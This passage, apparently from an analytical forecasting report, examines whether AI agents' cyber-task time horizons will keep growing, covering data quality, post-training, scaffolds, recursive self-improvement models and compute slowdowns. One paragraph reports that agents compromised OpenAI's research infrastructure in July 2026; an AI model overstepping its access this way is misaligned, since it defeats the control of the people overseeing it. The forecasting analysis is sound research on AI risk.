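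Scale dependence can't explain all of the recent progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely cause. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that data account for most of the measured gains, and Patel and Han's experiment supports this for small models. Better data may help larger models less, because they have more capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages. Developers can improve the selection only so far, so the shortage of text limits this source of progress too.

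### Research has to grow to keep up

Economists describe how hard new ideas are to find by how much efficiency rises when the total research ever done on a problem doubles. The returns to research are 1 if efficiency also doubles, and below 1 if it rises by less. Epoch AI reports that estimates for AI software fall on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain.

Even at returns of 1, progress slows unless research keeps expanding. Suppose the total research done so far has tripled every year, and efficiency has tripled with it. If the amount of research done each year then stops growing, efficiency rises 1.7-fold in the first year, 1.4-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third, so tripling efficiency takes three years instead of one. Adding researchers may also speed up progress less than proportionally, because teams working in parallel duplicate some work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the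 Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for this by assuming that twice the research effort brings less than twice the progress.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and small tests can mislead. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared eight ways of training a model after pretraining, in about 240 runs, and found that their ranking changed with model size. The largest model had only 7 billion parameters, so the ranking could change again at the frontier. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale. Conversely, the Transformer's advantage was modest in small runs, so a developer who tested only small models might have underestimated its importance. A University of Chicago team found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past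 advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

It is unclear whether more or better researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments, a question that matters even more if AI systems take over much of the research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates that researchers and compute can easily replace each other in one model, but hardly at all in a second model that allows for experiments having to grow along with frontier models. The second model seems closer to how the field works, given how often results change with scale. If so, a compute shortage would slow algorithmic progress both by reducing the gains from existing methods and by delaying the discovery of new ones.

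### Post-training and scaffolds

Cyber tests measure a finished agent, which benefits from everything developers do after pretraining. Estimates of algorithmic progress largely leave out this work, because developers rarely publish how much compute it takes. Epoch AI lists individual post-training techniques that usually improve performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. But the only yearly rate of improvement it found was an informal figure of 3 times from Anthropic, given without explanation.

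*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models also held for later ones, but in mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a uniform sixfold gain every year, which should have raised scores on all tests that weren't saturated. It fits better with algorithmic progress concentrated on tasks where a program can check the answer, as it often can in cybersecurity.

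Scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools, can also raise scores without changes to the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey of agent design, collected results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 34% and 54% depending on the scaffold. For the later Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73% to 78%, and a scaffold of about 100 lines of code did almost as well as the best one.

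That pattern suggests stronger models need less help, but it may not hold elsewhere. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require research and tool use. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 gained more from elaborate scaffolds than Anthropic's weaker models did, and its score varied by up to 28 percentage points. This contradicted the study's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) likewise found that instructions written for a particular set of puzzle games still helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

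The success curve used to calculate time horizons gives a rough estimate of how much such gains lengthen them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that, on a harder set of software problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. If success falls off gently with task length ($k = 1$), this raises the time horizon by almost half, which is less than three months of progress on a trend that doubles every 4.7 months. An attacker with a better scaffold than AISI's may therefore be somewhat ahead of the measured trend. Scaffolds would make the trend steeper only if they kept improving and testers kept adopting the improvements.

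### Did reasoning models speed up the cyber trend?

Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models, released in September 2024, improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that equals about 17 months of growth. In *AI software progress*, Epoch AI says the improvement was as large as the Transformer's on at least some benchmarks.

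The jump from conventional models to reasoning models can't account for AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, though, because AISI's fit begins with the first reasoning models, after most of that jump had happened. The steep slope must come from what developers did next, which was to increase reinforcement learning from a very small base, add practice tasks and teach models to make better use of long attempts. Epoch AI's general index shows the same pattern. Its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

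According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If that is correct, 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models came from post-training alone. The main evidence against the view that reasoning models caused the general acceleration is that Ho and colleagues' benchmark study dated its start to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. But this is weak evidence because the study's method is imprecise. In simulations without any acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average.

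Reasoning training is therefore the best explanation for the faster cyber trend, but it makes the trend harder to extrapolate because part of the speed came from the one-time scale-up of reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't tell how much of that boost is left.

### Could there be another jump?

Since 2012 there have been two steps of roughly this size, the Transformer in 2017 and reasoning training in 2024. If such steps come at random, once every seven years on average, the chance of at least one in the next two years is about 25%. Two events are too few to estimate the rate well, and the rate may have changed. Many more researchers are looking for the next step than in 2017, and they have far more compute, but the easier ideas may have been used up.

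The next jump in algorithmic progress may also depend on compute. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, so reasoning training would probably not have helped a model as small as GPT-2. Forethought argues that other methods that look useless today may become worthwhile with larger training runs. If so, past rates are a poor guide to whether progress will speed up or slow down, and a long pause in compute growth would make another jump less likely.

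A jump may also take a while to show up in cyber forecasts. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, but AISI's estimated doubling time didn't fall to 4.7 months until February 2026, 17 months later.

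## Could AI systems that do AI research keep progress going?

AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI methods. If better models speed up this research, and the resulting methods lead to better models, progress could continue even when compute grows more slowly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's own work has changed. Until 2023 its staff wrote all the code, then chatbots began to supply short snippets, and since 2025 agents have written and edited whole files.

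People call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. Some apply the term to any feedback from models to research, while others reserve it for models that build their successors without human help. A forecast depends on how strong the loop is, not on which definition is used.

### A loop that fades and a loop that grows

A toy model from *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) shows what determines whether AI systems that do AI research can keep progress going. In the model, a company has a fixed number of chips, just enough to run one AI agent that can do any research task. The agent produces one paper a month, and the discoveries in two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two agents. The next doubling takes more than two papers because the easiest discoveries come first.

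In the fading loop below, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, compared with one and a half times as many in the growing loop.

| Doubling of efficiency | Agents at work | Fading loop | Growing loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
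| 4th | 8 | 54 papers, 6.8 months | 6.8 papers, 0.8 months |

Research gets harder in both loops. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the number of agents. Taken literally, the growing loop would reach infinite efficiency after eight months, so some limit would have to stop it before then.

The general condition depends on $r$, the returns to research introduced in the previous section. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling takes

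$$2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. The loop sustains itself only if $r$ is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of software quality.

A loop that slows down can still produce large gains. If $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, the fifth takes more than three months, but software still improves about 30-fold in ten months.

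### How much faster would research have to go?

Making up for slower growth in compute would take far less than an explosive speed-up in research. If training compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year instead of 5, methods would have to improve sixfold a year to compensate, which is 1.6 times the present pace on a logarithmic scale. New methods would also have to make up for smaller gains from scale, so the previous section's rough split implies that their discovery would have to be 2.7 times as fast as it is now.

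A single speed-up in research would raise the rate of progress only temporarily. Suppose that $r$ is 1, the total research done so far triples every year, and new tools suddenly double the output of research. Efficiency then rises 5-fold in the first year instead of 3-fold, but only 3.4-fold in the second year and 3.1-fold in the third. To keep progress at the higher rate, each generation of models has to speed up research again.

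### The case that software could be enough

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do all AI research and the supply of chips stopped growing. They expect that the chips used to train such a system could run millions of copies of it, far more than the number of people now working on the best models. Progress would speed up at first, and its later course would depend on $r$.

To estimate $r$, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Their central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates for computer chess and linear programming, a standard type of optimisation problem, are 0.8 and 1.1, though both are less relevant to language models. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out much of the progress in post-training and new capabilities.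 They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because compute grew throughout the period they studied but would be fixed in their scenario.

At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes about 30% less time. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration at 30 to 60%, assuming people don't intervene. The historical data support a value of $r$ around 1, but the two large adjustments rest mostly on judgement, and whether the estimate falls above or below the threshold depends on them.

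In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year. They estimate about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same period.

### Experiments need chips

In 2024, OpenAI used most of its compute for experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A million AI agents sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for experimental results. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea of such an explosion.

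Eth and Davidson offer several replies. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. Agents could also check an experiment's design for mistakes before running it and stop it once the result is clear. Work on scaffolds, prompts and short training stages needs few chips.

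The replies are weakest for pretraining. If useful experiments must grow with the best models, as the previous section suggests, they won't come to need less compute. Fixed compute also rules out one kind of easy discovery, methods that only start to work at a scale nobody has tried. The replies are stronger for the later stages of training and for scaffolds, which account for much of the recent progress in cyber agents.

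The time needed to train a new model is another possible bottleneck. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each takes 25% less time, they would fit into eight months. But shortening the runs uses up efficiency gains that could otherwise have gone into better models. Training time therefore seems more likely to delay an acceleration than to prevent one.

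AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by only about half, no matter how fast research on that process goes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result a "growth spurt", a period of fast progress that ends when the unimproved part makes up most of the cost.

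An experiment outside the AI companies suggests how soon progress by AI agents can level off. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and contributors have made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR (2026) estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars.

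Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that quickly picks the apples it can reach but gets few of the others, even if it runs for longer. A better model can presumably find improvements that the previous one couldn't, so the agents' contribution may come in bursts after each new release. The contest covers one narrow kind of research on a tiny model, and the results are preliminary, but they are evidence against the idea that companies can get steady progress simply by running more agents.

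### What the AI companies measure

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

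At the start of the year, its median researcher used agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used over $600 worth a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. For each day a person worked, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 working days.

The monthly doubling that Epoch AI found in this spending can't last, because after another year at that rate the median researcher would be using about $2.5 million worth a day. Some of the growth may also have been a one-time jump. The software developer Willison (2026) guesses that the steep rise in late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

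Spending measures how much the agents are used, but not how much they speed up research. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures. Over the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

OpenAI reports that agents' success rates on its researchers' tasks generally rose from January to July. An AI classifier judged which attempts had succeeded, and OpenAI left out attempts with unclear outcomes. The writer Ramez Naam, by contrast, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

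Anthropic tracks the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", which by its own count rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Research doesn't necessarily speed up by the same proportion. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times as fast. It can go faster if the people freed from writing code help with review.

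These companies are measuring their own gains from agents they sell, and outsiders can't check the records behind the figures. Self-reported gains also vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a METR survey in which technical workers put their productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites a study of experienced programmers in early 2025, which found that AI made them less productive.

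Epoch AI's general capabilities index, an outside check, has risen roughly steadily since September 2024, with no clear acceleration yet. However, agents' total running time at OpenAI overtook its researchers' working time only in June 2026. Much of the research behind the models released that autumn was done before then, so a recent speed-up might not show in the index until 2027.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

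*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September by nine researchers, two of them at METR, concludes that the loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration". The paper calls its calculation rough, but the steps in the calculation show what the conclusion depends on.

The paper takes $r$ to be 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The loop then sustains itself if doubling software efficiency also doubles research effort. In Epoch AI's data, doubling the compute behind a model adds about 4.5 points to its score on the general index, and the paper assumes that doubling efficiency does the same. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must make research about 15% more productive.

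The paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher, to estimate how much each point adds in practice. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported is right, each of the 16 points added about 9% to productivity. A doubling of efficiency would then make research about 1.5 times as productive, but the loop needs it to become twice as productive.

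Changing one assumption at a time can move the result to either side of the threshold.

| Assumption | Gain per index point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 9% | 15% |
| Human work is only a third of the cost of research | 3% | 15% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 19% | 15% |
| Methods improve 10 times a year instead of 3 | 9% | 7% |

The adjustment for the cost of human work seems the best founded. A fourfold gain in engineers' productivity doesn't make research four times as productive, because research also needs compute. The one-third share comes from an older estimate of what developers spent on salaries when training models. The next adjustment in the table is made because recent models have probably helped more than earlier ones, so an average since early 2025 understates the current gain. The last adjustment uses Epoch AI's best guess for progress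 in methods, which raises $r$ to 2.1.

With all three adjustments, each point adds about 6%, just short of the 7% needed. According to the paper, the fourfold gain is itself very likely an overestimate. The data therefore best support "not yet", but the margin is too small to give much reassurance about 2027 or 2028. In a note for METR (2026), two of the same researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

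Developers could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing a few more numbers. The paper recommends that they publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the company, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

### What this means for a cyber forecast

The measured cyber trend already includes whatever help AI has given to AI research so far. Shortening the 4.7-month doubling time to account for coding agents would count that help twice. The trend would become steeper only if the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research grew stronger.

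If the loop strengthens, cyber test scores could be among the first to rise faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers acceleration more likely in tasks where a program can check the result, such as software development and mathematics, than across the whole economy. Such tasks would include many in cybersecurity, but progress against live defenders might not speed up at the same time.

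Full automation of AI research, with AI doing all of the work, would greatly raise the upper end of a forecast. If it fitted three years of growth at the measured rate into one, cyber time horizons would grow about 200-fold in that year instead of 5.9-fold. Even OpenAI doesn't expect full automation before 2028. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple its pace by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of past forecasts) gave an 8% chance. Those estimates predate most of the evidence from 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

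Cyber capability can also slow the loop. In July 2026, after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. In August it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The following week, the computing capacity given to models of Astra's class fell by 59%, but researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models, and the total barely changed. Restrictions like these delay work on the strongest models more than they reduce total research.

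Forecasters therefore have good reason to raise the upper end of their range, especially from 2028 onwards, but not yet to steepen the central trend line. They would have reason to steepen it if the doubling time shortened in tests with a fixed token budget, or if evidence from outside the AI companies showed that each new model speeds up research by more than the last.

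## What happens to a cyber forecast if compute growth slows?

If growth in compute slows, the cyber trend should slow with it, but how much that changes a forecast depends on when the slowdown comes. On AISI's trend, the best agents would go from cyber tasks that take an expert two hours to tasks that take a working month (167 hours) in about 30 months. If compute's growth rate halved now, this would take 60 months, whereas a halving two years from now would add only six months. Both estimates assume that a theory Whitfill and colleagues built for software tasks also holds for cyber tasks.

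### How the theory links compute to time horizons

The theory begins with the claim that a time horizon depends only on effective compute:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

Here $Y$ is the 50% time horizon, $C$ is training compute and $A$ is the multiplier for better algorithms. Doubling compute therefore has the same effect as making the algorithms twice as efficient. $F$ can be any smooth function.

The next equation describes where better algorithms come from:

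$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

The left side is the percentage rate at which algorithms improve, and $E$ is the compute that developers use for experiments. The equation has no term for researchers. More experiments speed up progress, by an amount that depends on $\lambda$. Progress gets harder as algorithms improve, by an amount that depends on $\beta$.

If $E$ stopped growing, algorithms would keep improving, but more and more slowly. Steady progress requires ever more experiments, and in the long run its rate settles at

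$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E$$

where $g$ is a growth rate on a logarithmic scale. In words, algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of experimental compute.

The horizon's growth rate follows from the first equation:

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

The number $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If developers always split their research and development compute $R$ between training and experiments in the same proportions, $C$ and $E$ both grow at the same rate as $R$, and

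$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_R$$

Compute contributes here through both bigger training runs and the experiments that improve algorithms. If its growth rate halves, the horizon's growth rate halves too. Halving is measured on a logarithmic scale, so fivefold yearly growth in compute would slow to 2.24-fold, which multiplies compute by five every two years instead of every year.

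This works only if $\gamma$ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it was constant from 2019 to 2025 because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates. They estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute.

In practice, the horizon's growth wouldn't slow immediately. If $\lambda$ is 1 and experimental compute drops to 2.24-fold growth, the rate of algorithmic progress would take about six months to fall halfway to its new level. Developers also need time to turn new chips into a released model.

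### A test on two model families

If $\gamma$ is constant, models that share training methods but differ in size should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, and the slope should be the same for every such family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

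A single slope fitted to 30 data points, with a separate level for each combination of family and benchmark, explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those levels ($R^2$ = 0.906). But the points levelled off somewhat at the top, where the largest models did worse than a straight line predicts.

One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which was too little for the largest model. To correct for this, each model's compute was replaced with the least compute needed to train a model that predicts text equally well, given the best balance of text and model size. This raised the $R^2$ to 0.949.

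The evidence is still thin, as they acknowledge. It comes from only two model families, and a slightly bent line, which implies diminishing returns, fits even better than the straight one, with an $R^2$ of 0.972. With the bend, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is seven years instead of two. The straight line must also hold far beyond the data. The tested models span roughly a 10,000-fold range of compute, and a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger than the largest of them.

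### Why longer tasks and higher reliability slip more

Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. Compute had grown at almost the same rate as the time horizon, so a tenfold increase in compute came with a roughly tenfold longer horizon. They projected future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecast, which Efrati and Muppidi reported in *OpenAI’s $350 Billion Computing Cost Problem* in September 2025. Under that forecast, compute grows at close to its earlier rate until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

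If compute growth slows, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The slowdown would delay the same milestone at 80% reliability by seven years.

The delay depends on how far away a milestone still is when the slowdown begins. If the old trend needed another $m$ months and growth drops to a fraction $f$ of its old rate, the delay is

$$m\left(\frac{1}{f} - 1\right)$$

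If growth halves, a forecast milestone is delayed by the time that remained until it when the slowdown began. If growth falls to a third, the delay is twice as long. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon takes longer to reach one month, and more of its growth happens at the slower rate. Milestones for longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason.

Newer data make the 50% forecast look too late. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. Even at the paper's slow pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach a working month in spring 2028, or in autumn 2028 if the true figure was 8 hours. Most of the four-year delay would then disappear, because the milestone would arrive at about the time the slowdown starts. The newer data affect the 80% milestone less, because the model's 80% horizon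 was only about an hour. On the same trend, that horizon would reach a working month in mid-2030, well after compute has slowed.

### OpenAI's plans have grown

OpenAI has since raised its spending plans. Early in 2026, the company expected to spend $32 billion on training that year, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. In February it told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on all compute by 2030. A July presentation put the figure at $856 billion, although Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the higher figure may include infrastructure that the lower one left out.

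Higher spending brings the milestones forward. If research compute were 43% larger at every date, matching the rise from $600 billion to $856 billion, the horizon would be about 43% longer on the paper's numbers, or half a doubling. Milestones would then arrive about four months earlier on the old trend, and about 11 months earlier once growth has fallen to a third of its old rate.

The slowdown remains, because the theory ties the horizon's growth to the growth of compute rather than its level. Briefly's *OpenAI doesn't expect to be profitable until at least 2030*, a short news summary, gives $121 billion for research compute in 2028, slightly more in 2029 and a drop in 2030. This fits the $440 billion total, which leaves about $220 billion for the last two years together. If spending stayed flat, compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which is 49% a year, or about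 a third of the earlier growth rate.

However, OpenAI's forecasts for later years have not reliably matched its later plans. In three successive forecasts, the cash it expected to burn in 2027 rose from $20 billion to $35 billion to $57 billion. The drop after 2028 may also disappear from later forecasts if investors keep funding the company. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) reports that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March is on course to run out by 2028, so the company will need new money when it plans record spending.

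### How long until a working month of hacking?

No one has tested the theory on cyber tasks, so applying it to AISI's trend is an illustration. The strongest models AISI tested had an 80% horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Reaching 167 hours takes 6.4 doublings from 2 hours, or 3.6 from 14 hours.

The table shows the number of months until the horizon reaches 167 hours, assuming that compute now grows fivefold a year and that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months while that growth continues.

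| Growth in compute | From 2 hours | From 14 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on trend | 30 | 17 |
| Halves after two years | 36 | 17 |
| Falls to a third after two years | 42 | 17 |
| Halves after one year | 48 | 22 |
| Falls now to 2.5 times a year | 53 | 30 |
| Halves now | 60 | 34 |
| Falls now to 1.5 times a year | 121 | 68 |

The 2.5-fold case matches the growth rate Epoch AI finds for the capacity of newly sold chips, and the last row assumes that companies stop increasing their spending. Epoch AI expects that developers could keep training compute growing fivefold for one or two years after growth in their total compute starts to slow, so the rows with a delayed slowdown are more plausible than those in which growth drops at once.

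A slowdown that begins in two years doesn't affect the forecast that starts from a 14-hour horizon, because the horizon reaches a working month before the slowdown begins. The slowdown matters much more for longer horizons. Starting from 2 hours, the horizon reaches a working year (2,000 hours) in 47 months on trend, or in 70 months if compute growth halves after two years.

Requiring higher reliability has a similar effect. If success declines gradually with task length ($k = 1$), a 99% horizon of one working month arrives 22 months after the 80% one. Halving compute growth after two years would delay the 99% horizon by 28 months and the 80% horizon by 6 months. A buyer who needs a dependable security agent would therefore notice the slowdown more than an attacker who can tolerate repeated failures.

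### Starting point and slope

Changing the token budget moves the on-trend date by 13 months, about twice as much as a halving of compute growth in two years' time would. Counting from April 2026, when the newest models in AISI's tests came out, the trend reaches tasks that take a working month in autumn 2028 with 2.5 million tokens and in autumn 2027 with 50 million. The 2027 date may still be too late, because recent models improved faster with the larger budget. But its starting point of 14 hours is less certain, because it is longer than any task in the suite.

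If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of 2, the forecast date shifts by one doubling time, which is 4.7 months on trend and 9.4 months if compute growth has halved. An error in the slope has a larger effect the further away the milestone is. The next table shows this for a milestone of one working month, assuming no slowdown in compute.

| Doubling time | From 2 hours | From 14 hours |
|---|---|---|
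| 4.1 months (lowest when AISI leaves out one model) | 26 months | 15 months |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 30 months | 17 months |
| 5.0 months (highest when AISI leaves out one model) | 32 months | 18 months |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus, since 2024) | 36 months | 20 months |
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 51 months | 29 months |

Lyptus's own starting point, which The Decoder reports as three hours at 50% reliability, gives a similar answer for an easier goal. A working month at 50% reliability is 33 months away on the 5.7-month trend and 57 months away on Lyptus's longer trend since 2019.

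If the time horizon went back to doubling every 8 months, it would reach one working month almost as late as if compute growth halved now. This could happen without a chip shortage if the faster trend came from a one-time boost.

### Did the link to compute already change?

Cyber progress has sped up, which is a problem for a theory that assumes steady growth. AISI's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7, so horizons grew about 1.7 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with no similar acceleration. Under the theory, either total research compute began growing faster or the number that links it to the horizon changed.

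Growth in total compute has sped up somewhat. OpenAI's spending grew 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it is now growing threefold a year. With chips improving by 49% a year in both periods, compute is now growing about 1.3 times as fast as before. These figures cover only one company and include compute for serving customers, but they suggest that compute can explain only part of the acceleration.

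Reasoning training probably explains much of the rest. It let developers get more capability from each unit of compute, which in the theory means a larger $\gamma$ or faster algorithmic progress for the same experiments. If that advantage faded and compute growth also halved, the doubling time would rise to 16 months, and going from 2-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month would take 102 months. This combination is extreme, but a forecast that changes only compute growth omits it.

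The returns to compute could also change gradually instead of jumping. Suppose each doubling of the cyber horizon takes 10% more growth in compute than the last, measured on a logarithmic scale. The horizon then takes 39 months to grow from 2 hours to a working month even if compute stays on trend, and 79 months if compute growth halves now. If each doubling instead takes 10% less than the last, the times are 23 and 46 months. A commenter replying to the forecasting critic titotal makes the same point about the AI Futures Model, whose results depend crucially on how much harder each doubling is assumed to get.

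### What could soften a slowdown

The theory leaves out researchers, which rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. Whitfill and colleagues tried adding human researchers, using an estimate that research depends about two-thirds on labour and one-third on compute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth then cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

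AI agents that do research could make a bigger difference. On the same figures, with compute previously growing fivefold a year, the total research workforce would have to grow about eightfold a year to cancel out a halving of compute growth. Hiring people can't come close to that, but AI agents might, if they can do the work and there are enough chips to run them. The calculation also assumes that extra labour can readily replace experiments, which may not be true in frontier research.

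*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two earlier forecasting models that include this loop. Both divide AI research into many tasks and let AI take over a growing share of them. Such models would usually predict shorter delays than Whitfill's, though a compute shortage would also leave fewer chips for the AI researchers.

Developers could also keep training compute growing at its old rate for a while by cutting back on experiments. Suppose a company uses 10% of its research compute for training, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in one of their checks, and the growth of its total compute halves from fivefold to 2.24-fold a year. It could still increase training compute fivefold a year for two years, by which time training would take half the total. If $\lambda/\beta$ is 0.95, as in the calculation with human researchers, and algorithms respond without delay, the horizon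 would grow at about two-thirds of its old rate during those two years instead of half. After that, the company would have less compute left to move from experiments to training, and it would have run fewer of the experiments that later models depend on.

The theory leaves out inference compute, which is another way to offset a slowdown. If compute growth halved now, the cyber horizon at 2.5 million tokens would be about 18 hours in 30 months, instead of 167. At AISI's rate of 2.9 times as many tokens for each doubling of the horizon, an agent would need about 30 times as many tokens to close that gap, or 75 million per attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra used about that many in its median run on Zero Energy, which cost $168.

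An attacker willing to pay that much might therefore barely notice the slowdown in that period, if extra tokens remain as useful on month-long tasks. Capabilities would still be lower than if compute had stayed on trend, because the same tokens would have extended the horizon in that case too.

Cyber and software horizons have doubled at similar rates, which makes it reasonable to apply the theory to cyber but doesn't show that both depend on compute in the same way. Running a family of open-weight models of different sizes on cyber tasks, including very short ones that the small models can sometimes solve, could test cyber's dependence on compute more directly. If the largest models fell below the line, as in the Llama and Qwen data, the delays in the table would be too short.

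## Do rising test scores mean rising harm from cyberattacks?

The forecasts so far concern what AI agents can do in tests. To cause harm, an agent must also succeed against real, defended systems, and a person usually has to want the attack and find it worth the effort. Scores could keep rising for years without more harm if defenders improved as fast as attackers. Harm could also increase without any rise in scores if criminals started using abilities that models already have.

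### What the tests leave out

AISI's simulated networks have no defenders or defensive software, and agents are not penalized for setting off alerts, according to its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A real intruder who sets off an alert may be removed from the network.

Even a small risk of detection adds up over a long attack. Suppose an agent can carry out all 32 steps of The Last Ones, but at each step there is an independent chance $d$ that defenders notice and stop it. It then completes the attack with probability

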